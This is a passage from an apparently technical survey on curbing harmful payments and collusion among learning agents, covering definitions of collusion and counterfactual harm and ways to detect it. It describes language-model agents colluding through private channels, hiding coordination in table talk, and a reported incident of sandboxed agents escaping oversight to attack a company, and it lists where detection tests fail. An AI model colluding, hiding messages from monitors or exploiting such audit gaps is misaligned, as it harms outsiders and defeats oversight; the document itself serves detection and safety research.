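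Play without payments is the best baseline for a rule about payments, because it isolates what the payments change. A designer can't reliably measure it by switching the payments off for a few rounds, since habits can outlast the payments that created them. In Escape Room, LIO's recipients went on pulling the lever for payments smaller than the reward they lost by pulling it. If B has learned to block for pay, it may go on blocking unpaid for a while, and C's loss would then look normal. The designer needs records from before the payments began, or a simulation in which nobody ever pays.

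### Definitions based on gains and losses

Definitions of collusion require the same choice of baseline. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) gives a standard definition. It drops the usual requirements of secrecy and intention, because victims suffer the same harm whether or not the collusion is secret or intended.

What remains is a comparison between two joint policies, π and π′, each of which says how every agent will act. The policy π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if

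Uʲ(π′) > Uʲ(π) for every colluder j, and Uⁱ(π′) < Uⁱ(π) for every victim i

where U is an agent's expected payoff. There must be at least two colluders and one victim. If π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, π′ is strongly collusive. A rule about payments needs only the weak version, because a payment can buy an action that would never be part of an equilibrium without it, as blocking is for B.

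The definition doesn't specify which policy to use as π. When A pays B to block in the original river game, A ends with just under 4, B with just over 2, and C with 0. Compared with unpaid idling, where each gets 2, A and B gain and C loses, so they are colluding. Compared with unpaid cleaning, where A gets 4, B gets 1 and C gets 4, A is slightly worse off, so under a strict reading of the definition they are not colluding, even though C loses 4 instead of 2.

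This happens because the colluders must gain. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* objects to that requirement because applying it means knowing each agent's utility, and it isn't clear that language models have consistent utilities. The paper's example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents were confined to sealed test environments. They exploited a software flaw to communicate without oversight and coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. None of the agents was obviously better or worse off afterwards, and the important effect was the damage to Hugging Face.

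The paper's own definition instead has an outside party, such as the platform's operator, decide which actions are harmful. A group colludes if its members communicate and this leads them to take harmful actions. Ideally, an observer would check that each agent would have behaved differently without the communication. That requires replaying events with some messages removed, which is often impossible, so the working definition requires only a correlation between communication and harmful actions.

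A rule about payments should likewise ignore whether the payer or the recipient gains. Learned incentive functions can pay for actions that don't benefit the payer, as LIO's did when it began rewarding cleaners that missed. If A's function drifted until it paid B for a useless action that also harmed C, a rule that checked whether A profited would allow the payment. The selective ban doesn't check for profit, but it applies only when one agent pays another, and nothing in the paper's account of the Hugging Face attack suggests that this happened.

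Labelling actions as harmful in advance works for those that are wrong in almost any circumstances, such as breaking into a company's computers. It works less well for actions that are usually innocent, such as bidding zero or leaving a river dirty, because a designer can only tell whether they harm someone by asking what would have happened otherwise.

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, do specify a baseline. They study agents that keep prices high by punishing any agent that undercuts. Their definition of collusion has two parts. The agents must sustain their behaviour by a credible threat of punishment, and a third party must do worse than under the one-shot Nash equilibrium:

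W(Q⁰) < W(Q^Nash)

Here Q⁰ is the course of play the agents have settled on, Q^Nash is the equilibrium repeated every round, and W is the third party's total welfare, with later rounds discounted. The third party doesn't have to be a player, so the definition can cover customers or the seller in an auction. Under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, victims have to be agents in the game.

Requiring a threat makes sense for price-fixing, where each firm is tempted to undercut the others. But that requirement would exclude the river deal, because A pays B every round and nobody makes a threat. A rule about payments could drop the threat requirement and keep the second part of the definition.

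It would still have the problems of the Nash baseline. Sivachandran and Paleja point out that there is no known efficient way to compute a Nash equilibrium in general, so their method for suppressing collusion allows other tests of defection. Their definition also refers to "the" equilibrium, but many games have several. If C gets 2 in one and 4 in another, someone has to choose which to use as the baseline.

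### Harm as a causal question

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define harm itself, without reference to collusion. The most widely accepted account holds that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. It requires a causal model, which is a set of equations that describe how each event depends on others, and a default action for comparison:

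h = Σ over y* of P(y* | what happened) · max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

Here y is the actual outcome, y* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and U is the affected person's utility. For each y* in which the person would have been better off, the formula takes how much better off they would have been, weights it by the probability of y* given everything that happened, and adds up the results.

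The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. The first treatment kills nobody, but with the second, 10% of all patients die who would have recovered untreated. If the default action is no treatment, the expected harm is therefore 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second.

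The selective ban formulated earlier can't make this distinction because it compares averages. Suppose A pays B to divert the river, which leaves C with 4 half of the time and 0 the other half. C's average is 2, the same as if B had idled, so the ban allows the payment. By the formula, the diversion has an expected harm of 1 and an expected benefit of 1. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the change in average utility, so both can be large even when the average doesn't change. Forbidding every payment that carried some risk to C would stop nearly all trade. Richens and colleagues suggest giving harm extra weight instead, so that an agent risks it only for a larger benefit.

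They also prove that a designer can't get the same result by adjusting scores for observed outcomes. Under mild conditions, for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, some change in the environment would make the objective favour needlessly harmful actions, even if the agent retrained afterwards. A penalty for paying to harm C would therefore need a model of what C would otherwise have had, not just a record of how C fared.

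#### Omissions

If harm means leaving someone worse off than they could have been, people harm each other all the time by failing to be generous. The standard example is a man who considers giving a friend a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Richens and colleagues address this by measuring harm against a default action. Keeping the clubs does no harm if that is the default, but if the man is a shop assistant and the friend has already paid, the default is to hand them over and keeping them is harmful.

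Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The person's utility ends up below the default.
2. The action, rather than some available alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They object that an agent that takes the default action can never count as doing harm. A doctor who follows the guidelines may prescribe a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction, but if following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the sensible comparison here is with no treatment. In the river game, the objection applies to A's payment for idling, which a designer would never catch if idling were the default.

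Beckers and colleagues extended their definition in *Quantifying Harm* to measure how much harm an action does:

harm = max{0, min(d, u′) − u}

Here d is the person's default utility, u is their actual utility, and u′ is what they would have had in the better outcome. If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest figure any of them gives. When B blocks, C gets 0 but would have got 4 if B had cleaned. The harm is 2 if C's default is 2, and 4 if it is 4. When A pays B to idle in the second game, the harm is 0 with the lower default and 2 with the higher one. If B had no way to clean the river, idling would do no harm even with a default of 4, because B could not have done anything better for C.

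The formula shows exactly where two people disagree about C's loss, but not which of them is right. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default and expect reasonable people to differ. Custom can settle which default applies. In the United States, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter, who depends on tips and nearly always gets them, but in much of Europe the same customer does no harm. By that reasoning, if B has cleaned the river every day for years, C's default is a clean river, and paying B to stop harms C.

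#### Harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Nearly everyone would say that Alice harmed Bob, but a simple comparison with what would have happened without her theft shows no harm, because he would have lost the clubs anyway.

Payments create the same problem, and an agent could exploit it to get any harmful payment past the selective ban by arranging a backup. Suppose A pays B to block C's way and has also promised to pay another agent, D, to do it if B doesn't. C gets 0 whatever B does. The ban compares C's payoff if B blocks with C's payoff if B idles, assuming that everyone else behaves as they normally would. Both are 0, so the ban allows the payment to B. It would also allow the payment to D if D did the blocking and B were the backup.

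Both causal accounts avoid this by holding some facts fixed. Given that Eve did not steal the clubs, Bob would have kept them if Alice had left him alone, so Alice harmed him. Likewise, given that D did not block C, C would have had 2 without B's action. A designer could also get the same answer by calculating the baseline with every payment removed, including A's promise to D.

The two methods differ if D would have blocked C for its own reasons if B did not. B's blocking still counts as harmful if we hold D's inaction fixed, but banning A's payment would not help C, because D would block C instead. A compensation rule would make A pay for a loss that C would have suffered anyway. A designer should let D's behaviour vary if the only aim is to protect C, but has a reason to hold it fixed if the aim is to keep agents from learning to do harm for money.

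Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues let the analyst choose which causal paths to count, and so choose the answer. Richens and colleagues reply with an example in which a soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy marksman will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put, and the soldier dies. Beckers and colleagues' definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first marksman never fired. A rescue would then have worked, so under their definition the officer harmed the soldier, even though nothing the officer could have done would have saved him.

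Some actions do harm but prevent something worse. In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car swerves into a fence and injures its driver, who would have suffered far worse injuries if it had gone straight. They call this harm but not "strict" harm. If B blocks C for an hour and this keeps D from blocking C for a day, strict harm is the more useful test, because C would want the payment to go ahead.

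Either definition would be hard to apply to a long game. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether an action caused harm is computationally intractable in general, though they expect most practical cases to involve only a few variables. Richens and colleagues' formula is easier to compute but still needs the causal model. A designer who runs a simulator has that model, but the operator of a live market has to estimate it.

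### Ordinary competition

Suppose 100 customers each buy a tool from firm C for $10. Each tool costs C $8 to make, so C earns a profit of $200. Firm A pays an engineer, B, to design a cheaper tool, which A then sells for $9. All the customers switch. Together they save $100, and C loses its $200 profit.

Suppose instead that A pays B to wreck C's machines and then charges the customers $12. C loses the same $200, and the customers lose another $200. Compared with play without payments, both deals harm C equally, so the selective ban would forbid both. But a ban that stopped firms from paying engineers would do far more damage than the payments it was meant to prevent.

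Competition law doesn't treat a rival's lost sales as harm in this sense. Idowu and colleagues describe collusion in human markets as firms conspiring to fix prices, rig bids or divide markets "at the expense of competition and consumers". A firm that loses customers to a better product has no complaint under that description. It is entitled to a fair chance to sell and to working machines, but not to the customers. A baseline of play without payments is therefore too generous to C here on its own, and the designer has to combine it with some idea of what C is entitled to.

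Causal models may offer a way to decide which losses count as harm without listing every right. Richens and colleagues' general formula can leave out selected paths from an action to its effects, so a designer could ignore losses that reach C through other people's free choices. This would exclude C's losses from the new tool, which hurts C only because customers freely choose it, but still count losses from the sabotage, which hurts C directly.

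The exemption for harm that results from other people's free choices should cover only choices the payer has not paid for. In Aghion and Bolton's example, a competitor loses because of what a customer does, but the customer is already bound by terms the seller offered. Similarly, when bidders in an auction take money to bid zero, the seller loses because of a choice they were paid to make. Even with this limit, the exemption could allow a payment for false advertising, which misleads customers who then choose freely. None of the sources discussed here has tested such an exemption on learning agents.

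### Games with a fixed total

In some games the payoffs always add up to the same amount. If A, B and C share a prize of 1, then

a + b + c = 1

whatever they do. A payment from A to B doesn't affect the sum. If a deal makes both A and B better off than before, c must fall by exactly what they gain. In a three-player game of this kind, every deal that benefits both parties is weakly collusive against the third.

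The selective ban then comes close to a ban on all payments. A could still pay B for something that didn't affect C, but A and B could not both profit from it. Harm can still be measured against play without payments. By that measure, the player shut out of an alliance in the Gifting game loses a third of the prize. The best joint outcome doesn't work as a baseline because every outcome has the same total.

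Whether a designer should forbid such alliances depends on what the game is for. Hughes and colleagues counted it as a success when two players in the Gifting game learned to ally. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* counts alliances as collusion in Liar's Bar, a purely competitive bluffing game in which partners can share their hands and agree not to challenge each other. The games differ in what the other players can expect. Making allies is the skill under study in the Gifting game. In Liar's Bar, two players can share information through a secret tool, which the standard offer describes to them as unfair to everyone else. Many card games have a similar rule, letting players exploit each other's mistakes but forbidding them to show each other their cards.

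The designer of a fixed-total game has to decide which losses are a normal part of play. If the rules of a three-player game allow alliances, no player is entitled to a third of the prize, only to the chance to compete for allies. If the rules forbid alliances, banning all payments is simpler than banning only those that reward harm, and it gives up very little because payments can't increase the total.

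### Harm spread over many outsiders

In August 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose pricing software had allegedly helped landlords coordinate rent increases across millions of apartments. Sivachandran and Paleja cite the case as an example of algorithmic pricing at the expense of third parties. Suppose a similar deal cost each of 2 million renters $10 a month. A designer who tested each renter separately and ignored small losses would find no harm, even though the renters would together lose $20 million a month.

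Adding up only the losses prevents gains from hiding them, but the total can still mislead, as Beckers and colleagues show in *Quantifying Harm*. Two policies might both cause one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. If one policy's victims are chosen at random and the other's all belong to a single poor minority, most people would judge the policies very differently, even though the total harm is the same.

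A similar problem arises with risk. Suppose one policy is certain to cost a particular person one unit, while another gives each of 1,000 people a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing one unit. The expected total loss is one unit in both cases, but people tend to find it worse to single out a victim. *Quantifying Harm* discusses a proposal by Heidari and colleagues to replace each probability p with a weight w(p) that reflects how people actually regard risks, and to add up the weights. The result depends heavily on the weights, and the paper notes that people sometimes exaggerate small risks and sometimes ignore them. The shared risk counts as 2 if people treat one in a thousand as two in a thousand, and as 0 if they ignore risks that small.

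This matters in practice when agents make thousands of payments. A trading bot whose payments cost a different stranger one cent each time does a little harm to many people. If the same trader loses the cent every time, the total harm is the same, but one person bears all of it. A designer can keep a running total of harm for each outsider and another for all outsiders combined. The combined total would reveal harms like the rent increase, and the individual totals would reveal a payer that keeps choosing the same victim.

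## Whether a designer can tell what a learned incentive function pays for

A learned incentive function is a set of numerical weights, none of them labelled "payment for blocking C". To apply a rule against paying for harm, a designer has to infer what the function rewards. How well they can do this depends on whether they have the function itself, a record of its payments, or only the agents' behaviour.

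### Querying the function

A designer with a copy of the function can test it by taking a situation from a recorded game, feeding it to the function together with the action B took, and noting the payment. The designer then changes only B's action and notes the new payment. This counterfactual query takes little compute because nobody has to replay the game. Trying four actions in each of 10,000 situations takes 40,000 runs of a small network.

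The queries show what A would pay for each action, but they contain nothing about what each action does to C. The designer has to estimate that separately. In a simulator, the designer can return to the same situation, make B take each action in turn, let the game run on, and average C's rewards over many runs. That gives two differences for each action a, both measured from the reference action a₀:

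Δp = p(s, a) − p(s, a₀)

ΔQ = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀)

The payment breaks the rule if Δp is positive and ΔQ is negative.

Suppose a designer queries two payers in the river game with the fence and gets the payments below. The figures are invented. One payer cares only about its own apples, and the other wants C to lose.

| B's action | Change in A's payoff | Change in C's payoff | Self-interested payer | Spiteful payer |
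|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Block | +3 | −2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Fence | +3 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

The self-interested payer offers nothing for cleaning because A would prefer B to do something more profitable. If the designer queried only idling, cleaning and blocking, the two functions would look identical. Querying fencing as well would distinguish them. Fencing gives A the same benefit as blocking without harming C, so only the self-interested payer pays for it.

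The designer can also measure how much of a payment is for C's loss:

[p(s, block) − p(s, fence)] / 2

C loses 2 points more from blocking than from fencing. Dividing the difference between the payments for blocking and fencing by 2 gives the extra payment per point of C's loss. This is 0 for the self-interested payer and 0.55 for the spiteful one. It would be 0.2 for a function that paid 1.1 for blocking and 0.7 for fencing.

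Both payers break the act-based rule because they pay more for blocking than for idling. A designer who only wants to enforce that rule does not need the fence, but it helps predict how each payer will respond if the designer cancels payments for blocking. The self-interested payer can buy a fence instead and lose nothing, whereas a fence is no use to the spiteful one.

In the many games that have no action like fencing, the designer could remove C from A's observation and check again what A pays for blocking. If A still pays 1.1 when there is nobody to block, C's loss can't be the reason. But the network may never have been trained on observations without C, in which case its output may tell the designer very little.

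Yang and colleagues came close to this kind of test when they exposed LIO's incentive function to scripted partners. Their partners played whole episodes, 20 for each measurement, so the payer's observations changed along with the partner's actions. This was useful in Cleanup, where a partner that cleans and a partner that misses fire the same beam from different places. A designer who swapped only the action could compare firing with walking, but not a hit with a miss. Many harmful actions are likewise harmful only in certain places. Standing still is harmless in most places but blocks C in a gateway, so the designer has to query each action in many situations.

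#### Very small payments

The last layer of LIO's function can bring a payment close to zero but never exactly zero. Almost every query will therefore show a small difference between actions, and the designer needs a threshold below which to ignore it.

The threshold should depend on what the recipient gives up, rather than be fixed. B gives up 1 by blocking, so an extra 0.01 won't make it block. But a losing bidder in a second-price auction gives up nothing by bidding zero, so an extra 0.01 is enough to wipe out the seller's revenue. The designer therefore also has to estimate B's payoffs to set the threshold.

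#### Payments that come later

A query about a single step can miss a payment that arrives later. Suppose A pays B 0.1 at every step while C is shut out of the field, whatever B is doing. At the step when B closes the gate, the function pays the same for closing it as for idling, so the query doesn't reveal the incentive to close it. If C stays out for 15 steps, B collects 1.5, more than the 1 it gave up by closing the gate. B will learn to close the gate because its learning rule credits each action with all the reward that follows.

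The remedy is to compare the total payment B can expect after each action:

P(s, a) = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ · pₜ

where pₜ is A's payment t steps later. The designer can estimate P in the same simulated runs as Q. But this gives up the main attraction of the query, which was that nobody had to run the game.

### Working from payment records

A platform that carries payments may have no access to the incentive functions that set them. It has a log of who paid whom, how much, what the recipient did, and perhaps how the third party fared.

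The simplest analysis is a regression, which fits a line to the log:

payment = b₀ + b₁ · (C's loss) + b₂ · (A's gain) + error

The coefficient b₁ estimates how much more A pays for each extra point C loses, with A's own gain held constant. In the river game, the regression could separate b₁ from b₂ only if the log included some rounds with fences, or something like them.

A straight line fits badly if A pays a flat bonus whenever C's loss passes some level. Conditional mutual information can pick up a relationship of any shape. It measures how much knowing C's loss, L, reveals about the payment, P, for someone who already knows the situation, S:

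I(P; L | S) = Σ P(p, l, s) · log₂ [ P(p, l | s) / (P(p | s) · P(l | s)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of payment, loss and situation. If payments and losses are unrelated within each situation, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the total are both 0. Suppose B blocks in half of the rounds in a given situation, and A pays and C loses in exactly those rounds. The result is 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no payment can give.

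However, the measure does not show whether a payment rewards harming C or helping C. A payment for cleaning that always helps C would also score 1 bit, so a designer would still need the regression or the averages to tell the difference.

#### When something else causes both

Both methods can give the wrong answer when a third factor affects both payments and losses. Suppose A pays B only for cleaning, which always earns C one point. A pays more often in the dry season, when waste builds up faster and C does badly whether or not A pays, so the payments coincide with C's losses even though the cleaning helps C.

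| Season | Rounds with payment | C's average payoff | Rounds without payment | C's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 10 | 4 | 40 | 3 |
| Dry | 40 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 50 | 1.6 | 50 | 2.4 |

Over the whole log, C gets 0.8 less in the rounds when A pays. A designer who didn't know about the seasons would conclude that A was paying for harm.

The same error can hide a harmful payment. Suppose C gets 6 per round when apples are plentiful and 1.5 when they are scarce, and blocking reduces these to 3 and 0. A pays B to block in 40 of the 50 plentiful rounds and 10 of the 50 scarce ones. C then averages 2.4 per round both with and without payment, so the log shows no correlation between the payments and what C gets.

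If the platform records the season, it can compare like with like. If it doesn't, collecting more of the same data won't help.

Another problem is that the most firmly established deals are the hardest to find in a log. If B has learned to block in every round and A pays it every time, neither the payment nor C's loss varies, so a designer cannot correlate the two.

#### Randomizing the recipient's action

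A designer can deal with both problems by occasionally replacing B's action with one drawn at random. The draw must not depend on the season or on anything else that affects C. If A then pays more after a randomly chosen block than after a randomly chosen idle, the action caused the difference, and the same is true of any difference in what C gets. In the seasonal example, if B cleaned at random in half of the rounds of each season, C would get an average of 2.5 when B cleans and 1.5 when it doesn't, which correctly shows that cleaning helps C.

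This needn't take many rounds. Intervening in 2% of 10,000 rounds gives 200 random actions, or 50 for each of the four actions. If C's payoff has a standard deviation of about 3 across rounds, the difference between its averages for two actions has a standard error of 3 × √(2/50) = 0.6. A loss of 2 would be easy to detect, but establishing a loss of 0.2 as firmly would take a hundred times as many rounds.

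LIO's training already makes every agent act at random some of the time, so each of an agent's n actions has a probability of at least ε/n, where ε is a small number that falls during training. With four actions and an ε of 0.1, B takes each action at least 2.5% of the time. A designer who knew which actions were random could analyse those rounds as an experiment without interfering further.

Fifty rounds of forced blocking, chosen at random for the test, would take about 100 points from C. A platform also can't seize a trader's account in a live market and place random orders, so the method is best suited to simulators and test runs.

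These three methods are standard in statistics, but no published study appears to have tried any of them on payments between learning agents, and how well they would work there is unknown.

### Inferring payments from behaviour

If one agent pays another through a channel the platform can't see, the designer's only evidence is the agents' moves and their results. This problem is much older than learned incentive functions. Economists looked for signs of collusion in firms' behavior, and computer scientists later tried similar screening on card games.

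Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, scored how much each poker player's actions helped or hurt every other player. Their method needs a value function, V, which estimates how much each player can expect to win from any point in a hand. The effect of player k on player j is the total change in j's prospects each time k acts:

effect of k on j = Σ over k's actions of [Vⱼ(after) − Vⱼ(before)]

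The results go into what they call a collusion table. Part of their example, from one hand between three players, looks like this:

| | Effect of A's actions | Effect of B's actions | Effect of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A | −3 | +13 | −20 |
| On B | +8 | −6 | −25 |
| On C | −5 | −7 | +45 |

C won the hand because the cards heavily favoured C. A and B both lost, so anyone checking only the winnings would have seen nothing suspicious about them. With the luck removed, the table shows that A and B each hurt themselves slightly, helped the other a good deal, and hurt C.

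Mazrooei and colleagues compute two scores for each pair from the table. Total impact adds up the pair's effects on themselves and each other. For A and B, it is −3 + 8 + 13 − 6 = 12. Marginal impact adds up how much better each agent treats its partner than it treats everyone else. A's actions were worth 8 to B and −5 to C, a gap of 13. B's gap was 20, so the pair scores 33. Both scores are negative for the other two pairs.

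The researchers had no records of real games with known colluders, so they generated their own. They trained colluding players to value a partner's winnings at 90% of their own, because the two might split the money afterwards. They mixed these with honest players, players who defended themselves against collusion, and "accidental" colluders, who were poor players that favoured whoever sat on one side of them. Each type came in a strong and a weak version, and every combination of three players played a million hands.

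Winnings alone would have been a poor guide to who was colluding. The weak colluders lost about 12 thousandths of a big blind (a standard opening bet) per hand. Weak honest players lost 15, and every strong honest player did far better than the weak colluders. Mazrooei and colleagues report that their method was effective on this data. They present it as a way to decide whom to investigate, and say it can't establish with statistical significance that a particular pair is colluding.

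Poker has a fixed total. The river game doesn't, and the scores behave differently there. Counting only B's actions, and measuring from idling:

| B's action | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C | Total impact | Marginal impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +2 | −1 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Block | +3 | −1 | −2 | +2 | +5 |
| Fence | +3 | −1 | 0 | +2 | +3 |

Total impact can't distinguish blocking from fencing, because it leaves C out. Marginal impact ranks blocking highest, but it also gives a high score to fencing, which harms nobody. A designer who wants to protect C would do better to ignore both scores and read C's column. The table also shows B giving up a point each time to benefit A, as one would expect if A were secretly paying B or if B were generous.

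In *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) measured collusion without a value function. They used the mutual information between players' actions, which is how much one player's move reveals about another's. In rock paper scissors, honest players who choose at random reveal nothing about each other's moves, so the score is 0. Two players who secretly agreed to make the same random move every time would score log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. They report that the measure detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock paper scissors, and they extended it to poker.

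This works in games where players have no legitimate reason to coordinate. But in Cleanup, one agent cleans because the other picks apples, so their actions would be closely linked even though the arrangement hurts no one.

### Reading language models' activations

When the payer is a language model, there may be no separate incentive function to query, because the same process produces its payments and its other actions. But a designer can read the messages the model writes and, if they run the model, can also record its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

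*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* tested whether activations reveal collusion within a group. Its training data came from 50 scenarios in which a four-agent committee voted between two options. The team ran each scenario twice, once with all four agents honest and once with a random subset who had a private channel and instructions to steer the vote while hiding their coordination.

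The team used these runs to train a probe, a simple classifier that scores how closely each agent's activations resemble a colluder's. They then tried five ways of combining information from the four agents. One took the highest score in the group. Another subtracted the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, expecting a colluding pair to score higher than the other two agents. A third measured how similar the agents' activations were to one another, without using the scores.

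The team tested four open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download, on tasks the probes had not seen. In one task, two agents cheated at blackjack. One counted cards and hid the count in ordinary table talk, and the other used the count to size its bets. The team measured the chance that a random colluding run would score higher than a random honest run, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. On blackjack, the best method for each model reached 0.99 or 1.00. By comparison, a Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts, with examples to guide it, caught 11 of the 20 colluding runs.

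Results were weaker on six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. The best method caught 38% of colluding runs when the threshold was set so that only 1% of honest runs raised an alarm.

The colluders in all of these tests had been told to collude, so the team also tried the probes on agents without such instructions. These agents checked each other's work, but a software fault kept them from seeing enough of it to judge. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. The best method scored 0.73 at picking out these rounds, the next best scored 0.64, and the other three did no better than guessing. Only 2 of the 229 rounds contained any written sign of collusion. The paper leaves open whether the agents were colluding or just using poor judgement, so it is hard to say how much of the failure is due to the probes.

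That result matters for learned payments because nobody instructs a LIO agent to pay for harm. A payer that learned by trial and error to reward blocking would be closer to the uninstructed agents, on which the probes did badly.

### Auditing teams with a secret channel

*Colosseum* approaches the problem experimentally, by changing the agents' surroundings. Its language-model agents work as a team on tasks such as assigning software jobs, scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies around hospitals. The auditors give two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they misuse it. The auditors then compare the outcome with that of a run with the same task and instructions but no private channel.

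To measure the results, the auditors have a language model read the messages and rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. They also calculate each agent's regret, which here means how much more it could have earned if only its own action had changed. The pair's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair. Calculating regret is a counterfactual query about actions instead of payments, and it is easy because each agent acts only once and the reward formula is known.

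Across 19 models, with ten matched comparisons for each, the private channel made the agents' messages sound more collusive, raising the message rating by 0.51 on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect on their behavior could be zero.

One model, GPT-4.1-mini, showed a gain in advantage when the auditors ran 50 comparisons, but they had chosen it because its effect looked large in the first round, and they describe the result as exploratory. When the auditors told the pair to maximize its joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained some advantage.

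The models whose message ratings rose most were not the ones whose advantage rose most, so a designer who monitored only the agents' conversation would have a poor idea of what they did. The ratings are also somewhat subjective. Three people who rated 36 of the transcripts agreed only moderately on some questions, and the language model's ratings matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched each other's.

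Neither *Colosseum* nor the study of activations tests payment functions. Its agents can talk privately but can't pay each other, and the auditors always know which two agents to watch.

The experimental design would still carry over well. A designer could run the same game twice from the same starting point, once with payments between a random pair and once without, and compare what the outsiders get. The average difference over many runs would measure how much payments harm outsiders relative to play without payments. This would not identify which payment was responsible, but it would show whether there was any harm to trace before the designer began querying the incentive functions.

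### Where the tests fail

#### Situations that rarely come up

If a designer queries 3,000 randomly chosen situations and finds no forbidden payment, the designer can be about 95% confident that such payments occur in fewer than one situation in a thousand. This applies only to situations drawn in the same way. A drought that comes once in 5,000 rounds would probably not be in the sample, and it might be when A gains most from keeping C out.

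Querying unusual situations on purpose creates a different problem, because training shapes the function only in situations the agents encounter. That may be why LIO's function began paying for misses. A designer who queried it would find a payment for a useless action that the partner almost never took. Whether that is a fault depends on how likely the partner is to start missing again. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents can keep their incentives correct by continuing to explore enough, which would also make the designer's queries more reliable.

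#### Harm that takes a long time

Noise builds up in C's payoff as a designer looks further ahead. Suppose each step adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1. Over a single step, six simulated runs of each action are enough to measure C's loss with a standard error of 0.6. Over 100 steps, the same precision takes about 560 runs of each action. A slow leak of waste into the river may therefore take far more runs to detect than a blocked gate that does the same damage at once.

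*Colosseum* avoids this by using single-step tasks, partly so that each result can be attributed to the agents' choices. It lists delayed outcomes among the things its audits leave out.

#### Functions that keep changing

An audit describes an incentive function at one moment, but LIO's functions keep changing during training. The Cleanup payer could have passed an audit shortly before it began paying for misses. The designer can either freeze the function once it passes, or audit it again at intervals and accept that it may start paying for the wrong actions between audits.

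An audit late in training may also miss the payments that first established a behavior. If B had formed a habit of blocking, as LIO's recipients formed a habit of pulling the lever in Escape Room, the auditor might find payments too small to explain why B was still blocking.

#### Payments tied to something innocent

Suppose A's function pays B 1.1 for standing on a certain square in the gateway to C's field. C loses 2 whenever B stands there, but the function may contain nothing that corresponds to C.

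A regression that includes both B's position and C's loss would attribute the entire payment to the position, so b₁ would be zero. Conditional mutual information would also be zero if the designer counted B's position as part of the situation. Both results describe the function correctly, but C still can't reach its apples. Under the act-based rule, the designer should leave B's position out of the controls and ask what happens to C when B moves onto the square.

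To find out whether C's loss affects the payment, the designer would need situations in which B stands on the square while C is elsewhere, or blocks C from a different square. If B stands on the square exactly when it blocks C, the designer cannot tell from either the log or the function whether C's loss matters.

Sometimes a payment that coincides with harm really is for something harmless. A might pay B to carry apples in the evening, when birds happen to eat C's crop, so payments and losses would coincide every day. Randomizing B's action would show that A isn't paying for harm, because C would lose as much on evenings when B stayed at home.

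### False alarms

Even an accurate test will mostly flag harmless functions if harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 incentive functions reward harm, and that a test catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. It flags 18 harmful functions and 49 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 67 flagged functions, or 27%, are truly harmful:

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.27

If half of the functions were harmful, the same test would be right about 95% of the time when it flagged one. Nobody has measured how common harmful functions are among learning agents. A designer who knows the test's accuracy can estimate it from the share of functions flagged, f:

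share harmful = (f − 0.05) / 0.85

With 67 of 1,000 flagged, the estimate is 2%. It is rough because chance alone would typically move the number of false alarms up or down by about 7.

Acting on every flag could make outsiders worse off as a group. Suppose each function belongs to a payer in its own copy of the original river game, where the harmless payers buy cleaning and the harmful ones buy blocking. When stopped, the 18 harmful payers buy cleaning instead, which raises their outsiders' payoffs from 0 to 4, a total gain of 72 points per round. Stopping the 49 harmless payers ends the cleaning and lowers their outsiders' payoffs from 4 to 2, a total loss of 98 points per round.

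A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harm. If a test performed as well as the activation probes did on their harder tasks, catching 38% of cases with a 1% false alarm rate, it would flag about 8 harmful functions and 10 harmless ones. It would miss the other 12 harmful functions, which would continue to reward harm.

Testing the flagged functions a second time works better. If the second test is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors, it will confirm about 16 of the 18 harmful functions and only 2 or 3 of the 49 harmless ones. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because a counterfactual query and a regression that rely on the same faulty estimate of C's payoff will tend to be wrong about the same functions. A designer could use queries for the first test, then try random actions in a simulator and measure C's payoff afresh for the second.

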